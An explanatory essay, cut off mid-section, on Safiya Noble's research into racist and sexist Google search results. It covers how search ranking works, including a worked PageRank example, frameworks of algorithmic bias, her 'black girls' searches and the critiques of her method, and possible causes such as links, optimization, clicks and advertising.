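# Search-engine bias and the claim that technology is neutral: Safiya Noble's argument and its extension to language models

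## How does a search engine work, and what counts as bias in its results?

In 2009 André Brock, then at the University of Michigan, told a friend, Safiya Umoja Noble, to see what happened when she Googled "black girls". Noble recounts in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) that the first page of results was largely pornography, although her query contained no sexual terms.

Noble entered academia late, after more than a decade in multicultural marketing, advertising and public relations. She earned a doctorate in library and information science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign with a 2012 dissertation, *Searching for Black Girls*, and joined the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2014. She won a MacArthur Fellowship in 2021. She set out to explain how a commercial search engine had come to offer pornography as the best available information about Black girls, who gained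 from that, and why so few people had objected. She argues that the advertising business behind search is connected to much older racist and sexist depictions of Black women, and that the public's faith in search as a neutral tool hides this connection.

A reader may not need any engineering knowledge to judge a page of search results. Noble points out that people criticise racist song lyrics on the radio without knowing how radio transmission works. Explaining how the results were produced is a different task, and so is changing them, for which she thinks technical knowledge is "absolutely necessary".

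### From query to results page

When somebody enters a query, a search engine looks through a record of the web that it compiled beforehand rather than the live web. In its guide for website owners, Google divides the work into three stages: crawling, indexing and serving results.

Suppose a youth club in Illinois puts up a page about its summer programme for Black girls. No central registry of web pages exists, so Google's crawler, a program called Googlebot, has to find the page, often by following a link from a page it has already visited. The club can also send Google a list of its pages. Googlebot then downloads the page and runs its code much as a browser would. It may be unable to reach pages behind a login, and it skips pages whose owners have disallowed crawling. It may never visit some of the pages it has found, because an algorithm determines which sites to crawl, how often, and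 how many pages to fetch from each.

Google's software then indexes the page. It analyses the page's text, title, images and image descriptions, groups the page with any near-duplicates, and picks one of the group to represent the rest. It also records such things as the page's language and how easy the page is to use. All this goes into the index, which works rather like the one at the back of a book, listing the pages where each word occurs. Google doesn't guarantee that it will index every page, and gives low quality as one reason for leaving a page out.

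Only at the third stage does the searcher come in. The software matches the query against the index and then puts the matches in order. Matching reaches beyond identical words. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* gives the example of a search for "change laptop brightness" that finds a manufacturer's page on how to "adjust" it. Ranking matters more for Noble's argument, since a short query can match an enormous number of pages and most readers look at only a few. Google says it weighs hundreds of factors. The ones it names include:

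- whether the words of the query appear in a page's headings or body text
- whether prominent websites link to the page (links were the basis of PageRank, Google's original measure of importance)
- how earlier searchers interacted with the results
- how quickly the page loads and how well it works on a phone
- where the searcher is, so that "football" brings up the Chicago Bears in Chicago and the Premier League in London

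The weights shift with the query. Freshness counts for more when somebody wants news than when somebody wants a definition.

This account comes from Google and describes its present system. Noble's book covers 2009 to 2015, when Google ran earlier versions. The broad sequence of crawling, indexing and ranking is the same, but nobody outside the company can say exactly how much weight Google gave each signal at the time of a given search. As Noble stresses, the platforms are proprietary, so even a public that understood algorithms well could not change them.

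A search results page mixes different kinds of results, and arguments about search bias often go wrong by treating them as one thing. The main list contains organic results, which are links placed there by the ranking system, each with a title and a snippet of text. Google says that nobody can pay for a higher position in that list. Sponsored results are advertisements that appear because an advertiser bid on the search words. Google now groups text advertisements under a single "Sponsored results" label that stays in view as the reader scrolls. Users have not always found the distinction obvious, and Noble cites survey evidence that most people could not tell paid advertising from the "genuine" results.

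Image results come from pictures on web pages, and Google is more likely to show them when a query seems to call for pictures. Many results pages now include an AI Overview, a machine-written answer above the links.

Autosuggestions appear before any of these, in the search box while the user is still typing. Google derives them from real searches and adjusts them for language, location, current interest and the user's own past searches. Its systems try to block suggestions that are hateful, sexually explicit or violent, and staff remove some of those that get through. Google states in a separate explanation of the feature that these rules do not apply to search results. The suggestions can therefore be free of such content when the results are not, so a test of one part of the page is poor evidence about another.

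### What makes a result biased

Every ranking favours some pages over others, and would be useless if it didn't, so people must mean something more than unequal treatment when they call search results biased.

The usual definition of bias in computer systems comes from a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, *Bias in Computer Systems*. They called a system biased when it discriminates against some individuals or groups both systematically and unfairly. A glitch that affects people at random is not systematic, so it does not count as bias. A lender's program that rejects applicants with a long record of unpaid bills is systematic, but Friedman and Nissenbaum did not consider it unfair. Based on their definition, algorithmic bias is a systematic and unfair difference in how a computer system treats or depicts groups of people.

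Engineers often use "bias" to mean something narrower than unfairness. According to Gizmodo's report on a 2017 lecture, the researcher Kate Crawford said that the term in machine learning usually refers to errors of estimation, or to samples in which some populations are over- or under-represented. A search engine could predict with perfect accuracy what most people who type two words want to click on and still produce a page that is unfair to the people those words describe.

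Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by its origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society and exists before anyone builds the system. Autosuggestions are the clearest example in search, because they draw on what people type. In 2013 an advertising agency based a United Nations campaign on Google's completions for phrases about women. Noble records that the completions for "women should" included "stay at home" and "be in the kitchen". The term "pre-existing" refers only to where a bias began. No Google employee had to write these completions, but someone decided that the search box should display popular searches.

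Technical bias comes from the limits of the tool, including the attempt to turn human judgement into something a computer can count. Google says its systems look for "quantifiable signals" of relevance and are not designed to analyse subjective things such as a page's viewpoint. A keyword match alone cannot distinguish the youth club's page from a pornographic one with the same two words in its title. Unless a filter catches the explicit page, the search engine has to separate them using other signals, such as links, past clicks and loading speed. A small club with a slow site and few links does worse on all of these signals, none of which measures whether a page demeans anybody.

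Emergent bias appears only in use, when a system's users or their circumstances differ from what its designers had in mind. For example, a search engine's ranking might adapt to adults who type "black girls" in search of pornography. The ranking may suit them well, but a twelve-year-old who types the same words for a school project would get the same results. Tests on the system's usual users would not reveal this problem.

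All three kinds of bias can affect a single page of results, and it is often hard to say how much each contributes. The distinction is still useful because the fixes differ. Engineers can add a signal or tune a ranking for different users, but they can't directly change what people believed before they searched. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020) therefore ends by calling for work on the social origins of bias as well as on the software.

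### What the harm consists in

The effects of a bias on people can't be inferred from its source. To describe those effects, researchers commonly use a distinction that Crawford set out in her lecture and Solon Barocas and colleagues drew the same year.

Allocative (or "allocational") harm comes from unfairly giving or withholding a good such as a job, a loan or bail. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of the research literature, divides it into lost opportunities and lost money. Noble mentions the example of software used in court to score defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues reported that the software's errors disadvantaged Black defendants.

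Representational harm is the harm of depicting a group in a demeaning, stereotyped or distorted way, or of leaving it out. It can occur without anyone losing a job or a loan. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that such depictions harm a group by affecting what people believe about it, and therefore its standing in society. Katzman, Wang and colleagues say this affects every member of the group, including those who never see the output. Their two search-engine examples are an image search for "doctor" that returned more men than women and Noble's results for "black girls".

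Noble's cases mainly show representational harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) distinguishes stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, and counts reducing people to a physical attribute as a form of demeaning. The page of pornography returned for "black girls" does all three, because it attaches one trait to a whole group, presents its members as bodies, and crowds out everything else about them. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), which concerns language-processing software, observes that stereotyping and erasure often occur together, because a stereotype treats a group as all alike and so hides the variety within it.

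Noble argues that a negative portrayal of their group does less harm to people with power, because others still treat them as individuals. Marginalised people get less of this individual treatment, so others judge them more by their group's reputation.

It is harder to establish how much harm search results cause offline. According to *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), representational harms are often "upstream" of allocative ones, though they can also do damage in their own right. For example, an employer might absorb a degrading image of a group and hire accordingly. But a record of search results shows only what the engine displayed, not how it affected people's decisions. For the effects of such images, Noble relies on earlier work by Black feminist scholars about older media. Experiments are needed to test whether search results change what readers believe.

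### The earlier critique

Doubts about whether search engines treat the web evenly are nearly as old as Google. *Shaping the Web*, by Lucas Introna and Nissenbaum, who had earlier worked with Friedman on bias, appeared in *The Information Society* in 2000, when Google was about two years old. By one estimate, the web then held some 800 million pages. The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article, *Searching Web Equality*, cites a 1999 study in which no leading search engine had indexed even a fifth of them, so a person using any one of them could not find most of the web, however good the missing pages were.

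Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically excluded certain sites and types of site and gave prominence to others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, and that prominence tended to go to "popular, wealthy, and powerful sites". This could happen at both the crawling and the ranking stage. A crawler that follows links reaches well-connected sites first, and a ranking that counts links then puts those sites higher. Prominence brings visitors, some of whom add further links. Owners with money can also pay for search engine optimization (SEO), the work of raising a site's pages in the organic results. The Illinois youth club would do badly at every step. Introna and Nissenbaum considered this a political matter as well as a technical one, because it threatened to narrow what the web could do for society.

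Their argument has had critics. Granka (2010) revisited it a decade later to ask which of the original concerns still applied, and held that changes in the technology called for new ways of measuring diversity online. *Does Google shape what we know?* goes further and denies that search engines shape attention at all. It argues that other media provide the content and Google merely channels people towards it, while users collectively decide the outcome. That seems right for a searcher who already knows which page they want, but it is much less convincing for someone who types two general words and reads whatever comes first, because the order of the results largely determines what that person reads.

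Noble builds on Introna and Nissenbaum and names a Stanford dissertation by Alejandro Diaz that corroborated their work. She argues that existing research on Google, including theirs, lacked "an intersectional power analysis", an account of how race and gender act together on the same people. She writes that research on race tends to treat men's problems as the general case and research on gender tends to start from White women, so both leave out Black women.

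Adding race and gender to the analysis changes who counts as harmed. Introna and Nissenbaum were concerned with the owners of obscure sites and the searchers who never find them. In their account, the engine distributes visibility unfairly, which makes their complaint close to an allocative one. Noble is concerned with the people the query names, who may not own a website or ever run the search. An engine could give small sites the same chance as large ones and still return pornography for "black girls".

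## What did Noble find, and how did she find it?

The page Noble found through Brock's tip in 2009 stunned her, but she thought it was an aberration that might pass. She began to research the problem after a second search in the spring of 2011, which Noble (2018) recalls in *A Society, Searching*, the book's first chapter. Her preteen stepdaughter and several cousins were spending a weekend at her home, and she went online to find something that would interest them. She liked to check results before showing them to children, so she typed "black girls" while the girls were still a few feet away. The page was again full of pornography. She had expected her own habits to shift the results, because she used that computer for her doctoral research and read a good deal of Black feminist writing on it, but they made no visible difference.

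Her accounts give different dates for the search. The book's introduction places a very similar one, also for her stepdaughter and nieces, in the autumn of 2010. *The Surprising Reason Why All Google Searches Aren't Created Equal*, an interview by Howard (2018), also points to 2010. The exact date matters little, but she recounts the earliest searches from memory, so the results pages she saved and dated are firmer evidence.

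Noble also repeated the search with her university students, an exercise she describes in *What Search Engines Say About Women* (Noble, 2012), an article for the feminist magazine *Bitch*. She asks the class to imagine a girl of sixteen, or even eight, looking herself up, and a volunteer types the two words. One year the top result was a pornographic site, and the next year it was a different one. The students tend to suspect that they made a mistake. They try quotation marks and make sure the computer isn't logged in to Gmail, in case somebody's past searches affected the results. Her latest class saw a better page, on which Black Girls Rock!, a nonprofit that was promoting a television special at the time, ranked high.

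The article came out in spring 2012, before the longer scholarly versions. *Searching for black girls* (Noble, 2012), the dissertation she finished that December, combined keyword searches with a history of how libraries had classified race and gender. *Google Search* (Noble, 2013), a paper for the journal *InVisible Culture*, examined a single results page in detail. The 2018 book added image searches, autosuggestions, incidents from the news and an interview with the owner of a Black hair-care business about the review site Yelp.

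### The page of 18 September 2011

Most of Noble's exact figures come from one screenshot. On 18 September 2011 she searched for "black girls" and sorted the first ten results:

- Five sexualized Black girls or led to pornography.
- Three were blogs about the social or cultural life of Black women and girls.
- One belonged to a British band called Black Girls, whose members were white men.

The tally leaves the tenth result unclassified. All the advertisements beside the list were pornographic or hypersexual, and the women in them appeared to be adults. Only half of the organic results were sexualized, a difference that matters for the dispute over what part advertising played.

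She also counted words on the first page. In a book excerpt published by Time, she reports four uses of a vulgar noun for the female genitals, two of "sugary", and one each of "teen", "hard-core" and "porn star". The 2013 paper attributes all four uses of the vulgar noun to the top result, which would mean that a single site supplied much of the crudest language on the page.

In 2010 the top result was another pornographic site with an explicit name, and by the end of 2012 it was a site whose name called Black girls sexually easy. Noble reported an improvement between those dates. The magazine article carries a note dated 15 April 2012 thanking Google for a recent change that had displaced pornography as the main result, but the 2013 paper and the book put the change in August. Both dates could be right if the results went back and forth, as they had in her classes. She told readers of Time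 that she repeated the search at least once a month and could not say whether her article had influenced Google. She also found that searches for Latina and Asian girls still returned sexualized results after the page for Black girls had improved.

### Other searches, other people's searches

On 25 January 2013 Noble captured Google's autosuggestions for "why are black people so", "why are black women so" and "why are white women so". The book's cover reproduces nine completions for Black women, including "angry", "loud", "lazy" and "sassy", but also "attractive" and "confident". The comparison between Black and white women is one of the sounder ones in the book because she captured both sets of suggestions on the same day.

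Her image searches are harder to compare. She searched for "ugly" on 5 January 2013 and for "beautiful" on 4 December 2014, both times without adding the word "women". Because the searches were nearly two years apart, differences between the results could partly reflect changes at Google. On 15 September 2015 she searched for images of "professor style" while logged in to her own account. She was a Black woman and a professor, but the results did not reflect professors who looked like her. Noble treats all these results as evidence of how Google's system represents ideas such as beauty or professional standing to the public.

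The *Bitch* article contains more informal trials. A search for "women athletes" brought up lists of the sexiest ones. Noble guessed that feminist periodicals would rank poorly, so she searched for "women's magazines" and gave up on the eleventh page of results without finding *Bitch*. A search for "black women" brought up pages about angry Black women and articles on why Black women were supposedly less attractive.

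In 2013 Noble also searched for "white girls" and for terms for Asian, Indian and Latina girls, and concluded that Google commercialized or sexualized girls of every group, or presented them as curiosities. This complicates the racial part of her case. The word "girls" may explain some of the results for "black girls", because pornographic sites use it for adult women of all races. The publisher's description of Noble's book, however, calls the results for "white girls" "radically different". To show how much race added, she would need results for both queries from the same day, classified by the same rules, but the 2013 paper gives counts only for "black girls".

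On 6 June 2016 Kabir Ali, a Black high-school student in Virginia, posted a video of himself searching Google Images for "three black teenagers". The results showed police mug shots. When he changed "black" to "white", he got wholesome pictures of smiling young people. This comparison isolates race most clearly, because the queries differed by only one word and neither mentioned crime. The video went viral within 48 hours. Google called the results an anomaly beyond its control, and Noble asked a reporter who, if not Google, was responsible for Google's algorithm.

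One of Ali's followers soon found that a similar search for white teens now included a criminal, while more of the pictures of Black teens were wholesome. Noble attributes the change to an adjustment by Google. That is possible, but wide coverage of the story would also have put many new pages and pictures online for the ranking system to find.

Another image search went viral the same year. People who searched for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" saw mainly Black women with natural hair, while searches for "professional" hairstyles brought up white women. Noble learned of both this case and Ali's through the news. Such cases can show that a failure occurred, but they are a poor guide to how often failures occur, because people share results pages that are shocking.

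Noble's gravest example is Dylann Roof, a white supremacist who killed nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, on 17 June 2015. In a manifesto, Roof traced his views to the case of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whose killer was acquitted. Roof wrote that the case had led him to type "black on White crime" into Google, where he found the website of the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Noble argues that the search engine gave him propaganda instead of official crime statistics, which show that most offenders and victims are of the same race. Pacific Standard's *Dylann Roof's Fateful Google Search* observed that most discussion of his motives had ignored his search history.

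This is the case in which Noble links search results most directly to violence, but the evidence is thin. It rests on the killer's own account of himself, and nobody can know what he would have done after reading a better page. Unlike "black girls", Roof's query already contained the idea that he said the results confirmed, so he may have met that idea elsewhere. His account is still a good reason to examine what Google returned for such a query. Noble is cautious in the book's introduction, where she writes that he "allegedly" used Google in forming his attitudes.

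### How she read a results page

Noble uses the linguist Norman Fairclough's version of critical discourse analysis, which studies how texts and images help keep some groups in power over others. The method has three steps, and the 2013 paper applies each to the page of 18 September 2011.

The first is description. Noble recorded the words in the headlines, web addresses and summaries, along with their order and position. From this record, she counted the words and sorted the ten results.

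The next step is interpretation, which examines how people produce a text and how readers understand it. Noble clicked on the top organic result and the first advertisement to see whether the sites matched their descriptions. She also considered who influenced the page, including site owners, advertisers, Google's engineers and the people searching. She stresses that the searcher had not typed "porn" or "sex". It didn't matter to her how many people searching for Black girls wanted pornography, because those who didn't want it saw the same results.

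The last step, explanation, relates the page to the society around it. Noble examines how white Americans historically depicted Black women, especially the stereotype of the Jezebel, a sexually insatiable woman. Under slavery the law treated Black women as property and did not recognise their rape as a crime. The Jezebel image helped to justify this by suggesting that they were always willing. To show that the stereotype persisted, Noble uses more than a century of objects from the Jim Crow Museum of Racist Memorabilia in Michigan. She argues that a page on which half the results offer Black women for sex continues that tradition, whatever anyone at Google intended.

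Noble sees the British band's site as white men taking one of ten places on a page about Black girls, perhaps with the help of search engine optimization. A simple count might miss this and log the site as harmless, since it contains no pornography. Another reader might see only a coincidence of names. Noble sorted the results herself, and her method has no rule for settling such disagreements. In a conventional content analysis, a second person would sort the same results independently, and the researchers would report how often the two agreed. This check would probably change little for pornography, but it matters more for judgements such as whether a page of "beautiful" people expresses a racial ideal.

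Noble says openly that she asks her questions as a Black woman, and she draws on Black feminist scholarship and critical race theory, which studies how law and institutions sustain racial inequality. A researcher who had never had to look herself up under the words "black girls" might well not have thought to search for that phrase.

### The argument in steps

Noble does not lay out her case as a formal proof, but her writings support this reconstruction:

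1. Between 2009 and 2012 Google repeatedly answered the query "black girls", which contains no sexual term, with pornography.
2. Those results repeated a demeaning stereotype of Black women that is much older than the web.
3. People trust search engines and take the top results to be the most popular or the most credible.
4. Popularity does not fully explain the order of results, because Google's design choices and commercial interests also shape it.
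5. Black women and girls can do little to correct the results, since other searchers outnumber them and advertisers can outspend them.
6. Because the public thinks of search as neutral, it blames such results on users or on chance and lets the company off.
7. Similar results keep appearing for other queries and other groups after Google has repaired the ones that drew complaints, so they are not isolated glitches.

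Conclusion: commercial search reinforces racism and sexism, and does so as part of its normal working. Noble's name for this is "algorithmic oppression".

As evidence that the public trusts search engines, Noble cites a 2005 survey by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, in which 64 percent of respondents considered them a fair and unbiased source. She uses a thought experiment to illustrate how little influence minorities have on search rankings. If every Black girl in the country searched for herself, people looking for pornography would still outnumber them, and a ranking that learned from clicks would favor the results that the larger group chose. A screenshot of the results can't show what Google's commercial interests contributed to the ranking.

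Some steps in Noble's argument can also fail without undermining the others. If popularity explained the whole ranking, the charge that Google's pursuit of profit put the pornography there would be weaker. The page would still have been demeaning, and a girl who found it would have been no better off.

### What the searches can support

The book became a best-seller, and most reviewers welcomed it. Kara (2019), in *Book Review*, called it timely and important. Thatcher (2019), in *Book Review Symposium*, a collection in the geography journal *Antipode*, praised it for addressing a subject that critical studies of technology too often overlook. He admitted that his own work had concentrated on class. Academic journals were still publishing reviews seven years later, including Jones's *Review of Algorithms of Oppression*.

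Some readers have claimed more than Noble's evidence supports. Christian (2019) wrote that the book completely nullifies the argument that technology is neutral. A handful of bad results pages can refute the claim that Google's results were always fair, but people mean several other things by "neutral". Christian also lists white supremacist publications among the results for "black girls", although Noble's tally of the September 2011 page includes none. The publisher's description refers to sexual results in the present tense, though by Noble's own account they had largely receded years before the book came out. Technology and Society's *Book Review* (2019) was more careful. It called the book well researched and pointed out that its examples ran from 2010 to 2016 and that Google had since changed its algorithm to some degree.

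Noble anticipated the complaint that her evidence would date. She writes in the first chapter that the book captures search from 2009 to 2015 and will be "a historical rather than contemporary study" by the time anyone reads it. She says she uses "only a handful of illustrative searches" and aims to interpret what such results mean in light of American history. This fairly answers the objection that the page looks different today. Historians often study single documents, and a page that millions of people could have called up in 2011 is worth studying even if Google replaced it in 2012.

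Noble's searches are weaker evidence of how common the problem was. She chose her queries by hand, sometimes on a hunch that they would turn out badly. A study of frequency would have to fix a list of queries beforehand, run them all from many places on many days, and count the unobjectionable pages along with the offensive ones. Without that denominator, a reader can't tell whether one identity query in two went wrong or one in two hundred. Yet she claims that algorithmic oppression is "fundamental to the operating system of the web". Her examples involve different groups and different parts of the results page over several years. They also show that Google's repairs to one query did not prevent trouble with the next, but they don't establish that such results were normal.

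Ryan Burns, a geographer at the University of Calgary, wrote the most searching critical review (Burns 2019, in *Book Review Symposium*). He agreed with much of the book's politics but thought its method unsound. He objected first that Noble shows only the output of algorithms, never the algorithms themselves. Companies often test several versions of a ranking system at once, and each version links many parts, so a screenshot can't reveal which part produced a given result. He added that Noble distinguishes between ordinary results, Google's advertising system and site owners' efforts to climb the rankings, but later uses the word "algorithm" for all three.

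Noble conceded in 2013 that nobody outside Google could see the algorithm, and wrote that she was therefore drawing attention to the output, whatever the company intended. The output is the right thing to examine for claims about what the page showed and what it meant. Claims about why Google showed it need other evidence, such as the company's documents, the behaviour of advertisers or experiments on the ranking.

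Burns next objected that Google adapts results to a searcher's location, history and presumed characteristics, so Noble's page might reflect what the company knew about her. Noble can reasonably reply that her history of reading Black feminist work should have made pornographic results less likely, and that her students got similar results after checking that nobody was logged in. Her 2013 paper also cites research by Martin Feuz and colleagues to support the view that personalization changed results less than the public believed. She had been less confident in *Bitch*, where she wrote that location, past searches and pornography filters all affected the page, and that teaching in the Midwest might have affected what her classes saw. Personalization therefore limits what she can say about the American public as a whole, but it does little to weaken the finding that Google gave these results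 to several people who had not asked for pornography.

Burns's last objection concerns the word "reinforce" in the book's subtitle. He finds that the book sometimes describes Google's results as helping to create racism, much as a demeaning film might, and sometimes as merely revealing racism that already runs through the web. Noble argues in the 2013 paper that search technologies do both, reflecting a society's values and then reproducing them. The two accounts are compatible, but they need different evidence. Matching the results with older stereotypes is enough to show that they reflected existing racism, and the comparison with the Jezebel does that well. Showing that they strengthened it requires evidence about readers, which screenshots don't contain. Noble relies instead on Fairclough's general principle that texts and images influence belief.

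## Why did Google return those results?

Noble's screenshots can't show why Google ranked the results as it did, so an explanation has to start with how the ranking worked in general. The most useful evidence is the paper in which Google's founders described their original design, along with the internal emails, slides and sworn testimony that became public through the 2023 trial in *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case.

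Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* describes a slide that lists three "pillars" of ranking: a page's text, the links pointing to it, and what users do with it. Text alone explains little here, because the youth club's page matches the query as well as a pornographic one does.

### Links

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, presented a prototype of Google that covered 24 million pages. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, they complained that existing engines buried good pages under junk. On one popular engine, the top result for "Bill Clinton" was a joke-of-the-day page. Brin and Page wanted a measure of importance that did not depend on what a page's owner wrote on it, so they borrowed the idea of academic citation. They treated each link to a page as a citation and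 gave more weight to links from important pages.

The result was PageRank, which in its usual form is:

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/L(j)

- PR(i) is the score of page i.
- N is the number of pages in the collection.
- j stands for a page that links to page i, and Σ means adding up over all such pages.
- PR(j) is the score of page j.
- L(j) is the number of links going out of page j, so each page divides its influence equally among the pages it links to.
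- d is the damping factor, a number between 0 and 1 that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85.

Brin and Page explained the formula with an imaginary "random surfer". At each page, the surfer follows one of its links with probability d, and otherwise gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there. Dividing by N makes the scores add up to one, as they intended, although their printed formula omits the division. Each score depends on other scores, so a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

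Take a collection of five pages that all match the same query. A pornographic page, the hub, exchanges links with two helper pages that its owner has set up. The other two are community pages that link to each other. With d = 0.85, the first term is 0.15/5 = 0.03 for every page. Writing H for the hub, A for each helper and C for each community page:

- H = 0.03 + 0.85 × (A + A)
- A = 0.03 + 0.85 × H/2
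- C = 0.03 + 0.85 × C

Putting the second line into the first gives H = 0.081 + 0.7225 × H, so the hub scores about 0.292 and each helper about 0.154. Each community page scores 0.2. The calculation uses only links, so the hub ranks first regardless of what the pages contain or whether anyone likes them. If the owner adds a third helper, the hub rises to about 0.320 and each community page falls to 0.167, even though the community pages haven't changed.

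Brin and Page also mentioned a variation in which the bored surfer always jumps to one chosen page or a small group of pages. They thought this could make the system "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead". If the surfer in the five-page example always restarts at one of the community pages, that page scores about 0.54, its partner 0.46, and the hub and helpers zero, because the surfer can't reach them by following links from that page. The links are the same as before, and the scores changed because someone chose which page to trust.

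Google seems to have moved in this direction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a trial exhibit of notes from a call between Hyung-Jin Kim and an expert witness, describes PageRank as a single signal relating to "distance from a known good source". PageRank now feeds into a broader score for page quality.

Links helped determine rankings in 2011, but Noble's screenshots don't show whether they favoured the pornographic sites on her results page. The screenshots contain no link counts, and a well-linked blog could have outscored a poorly linked pornographic site.

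### Optimization and link campaigns

Site owners actively seek links. In 1998, Brin and Page already considered companies that manipulated search engines for profit a serious problem, and by the time of Noble's book, search engine optimization was a multibillion-dollar industry. Its practitioners rewrite a page's text and code, rearrange a site's navigation and run campaigns to attract links. Noble knew this work from her years in advertising. She told Digital Trends, in *Can an algorithm be racist?*, that people in the industry discussed "how to game Google for our clients".

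Google bombing uses links to attach a phrase to a page that may have nothing to do with it. It exploits a feature of Brin and Page's original software, which credited the clickable words of a link to the page it pointed to, because those words often described the page better than the page's own text did. A page could therefore rank for words that appeared nowhere on it. To set off a Google bomb, many people link to the same page from their own sites using the same clickable phrase, and the software counts each link as a separate description of the page.

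Noble traces the term "Google bombing" to 2001, when Adam Mathes linked the words "talentless hack" to a friend's website. By 2005, a search for "miserable failure" brought up President George W. Bush. Senator Rick Santorum was another target. These campaigns show that an organised minority could decide what a search returned, whatever most people meant by the phrase.

They probably don't explain the results for "black girls", however. Nobody has produced evidence of such a campaign, and pornographic sites didn't need one, since they used the words themselves. Ordinary optimization is a likelier cause. Visitors were worth money to these sites, and the top place passed from one pornographic site to another between 2010 and 2012, as one would expect if several businesses were competing for it. But changes in Google's own software could also have caused this turnover, and no records have surfaced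 of what any of these sites did to raise its position.

Such questions are harder to settle because Google keeps details of its algorithms secret, which it says is partly to prevent manipulation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* reports that when Google appealed an order to share data with competitors, it argued that disclosure would let spammers reverse-engineer some of its algorithms.

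### The supply of pages

A search engine can only rank pages that exist. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing company Black Girl Digital, made this point to The Markup in 2020, when its reporters found that Google's planning tool for advertisers also associated "Black girls" with pornography. Shambo thought pornography companies had probably been better at producing material for those words than the people who wrote for young Black women. "There is just not enough editorial content being created," she said. She wanted Google to change its tool, and also wanted Black-owned businesses to publish more and choose better keywords.

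Noble answered that many Black communities were already online and that search engines "didn't quite seem to sync up" with them. Neither she nor Shambo gave a count of pages.

Both could be right, because a shortage can be relative or absolute. If pornographic pages outnumber the rest by a hundred to one, they have many more chances to score well on links, text and clicks. But filling the first page of results with something else requires only ten decent pages, and three blogs about Black women's lives already appeared there in 2011. The results also improved within about a year, which would be surprising if the web had held almost nothing else. Some of the improvement may have come from new material, such as coverage of the Black Girls Rock! television special. A lack of pages could have made good results less likely, but it is unlikely to have forced Google to give half the page to pornography.

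### Clicks

The antitrust trial produced much firmer evidence about clicks. The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) describes Navboost, a ranking signal that records which results people clicked for each query. Google logs what they choose, whether and how quickly they return to the results page, and how long they hover over a result. It pools these records across users, so a page that earlier searchers chose can rank higher for later ones. Navboost used 18 months of data until 2017 and has used 13 months since. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025) cites a former Google engineer, Eric Lehman, who described Navboost as more like a big table than a machine-learning system.

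Google's employees were frank about how much they relied on users' reactions. "If a document gets a positive reaction, we figure it is good," they wrote in one internal document. In a presentation, staff attributed Google's "magic" to its two-way dialogue with users.

Although the trial took place long after Noble's searches, Google was already learning from user feedback when she first searched for "black girls". The court quotes an internal document that describes such learning as "perhaps the central way that web ranking has improved for 15 years". The document discusses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and must predate the 2023 trial, so the 15 years began between 2003 and 2008.

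Click records weaken Noble's argument that popularity cannot explain why pornography appeared when the searcher had not typed "porn". They can explain it: if enough people who type "black girls" click pornographic results, the system starts to associate those words with pornography and shows it to everyone who types them. But the same mechanism supports her worry that other searchers outnumber Black girls.

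How strongly clicks affected this particular query is unknown. The court examined Google's ranking in general and published no click records for "black girls".

### Why popularity does not settle the order

Knowing exactly what people want does not determine which results to show them. Suppose 1,000 people type an ambiguous phrase. Of these, 600 want pornography, and the other 400 are split evenly among a youth programme, a film, health advice and a band. The search engine has these numbers and plenty of pages of every kind, and each person needs only one suitable result.

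The engine could rank each page separately, by the chance that a searcher wants it. Every pornographic page then has a 60 percent chance and every other page 10 percent, so pornography fills all ten places and the other 400 people find nothing they want.

Alternatively, the engine could choose the results page that serves as many people as possible. One pornographic result serves 600 people. A second would serve nobody new, whereas results about the youth programme, the film, the health advice and the band would each serve another 100. These five results satisfy all 1,000 people, so the engine can fill the other five places with anything, even five more pornographic results, as in the second row below.

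| Results page | Suitable results, added up over all searchers | People who find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pornographic results | 6,000 | 600 |
| Six pornographic results and one for each other aim | 4,000 | 1,000 |

Each page is better by one of these measures. The numbers about users are identical, and somebody at the company has to decide what to count. The case for the mixed page depends on one result being enough. People who wanted to choose among several pornographic sites would be less happy with that page.

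In practice a search engine has to infer what people want, partly from clicks, and people can only click on the results it shows them. If it has been showing the all-pornography page, its records contain clicks from the 600 satisfied people and none for the youth programme, so it would seem that everyone wanted pornography. Google can partly correct for this because it also logs signs of failure, such as people giving up and trying a new query.

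The example supports Noble's view that a ranking is more than a popularity count, but it can't show which method Google used, and the actual results page matched neither extreme.

The notes of Kim's call show that engineers have a lot of room to make such decisions. They set the curves and thresholds for almost every signal, sometimes by hand and sometimes by fitting them to clicks and human raters' judgements. They prefer this to more automatic methods because they can tell what to fix when something breaks. After criticism in the media, they can also change how a signal treats unusual cases. Noble had told The Markup that she wasn't sure most of Google's engineers knew which part of the code to fix. Kim's account suggests they had more control than that, but he was speaking in a dispute over whether Google must share its data, so he had reason to stress the skill that went into its signals.

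### Advertising

Noble's most disputed technical claim is that advertising helps determine the organic results. She writes that results which don't look like advertisements are "in fact influenced by the advertising algorithm", and that AdWords, the system through which Google sold search advertisements, "works in tandem with PageRank". She adds that Google tailors results to suit advertisers "by means of compromises to the basic algorithm". Elsewhere she says, less specifically, that Google may serve "an intersection of popular and commercial interests".

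These statements could mean that advertising influences ranking directly, with a payment or bid raising a company's page in the organic results. They could also mean that advertising influences results through incentives, because the need for advertising revenue affects what Google builds, fixes or neglects, without anyone moving a page on an advertiser's behalf.

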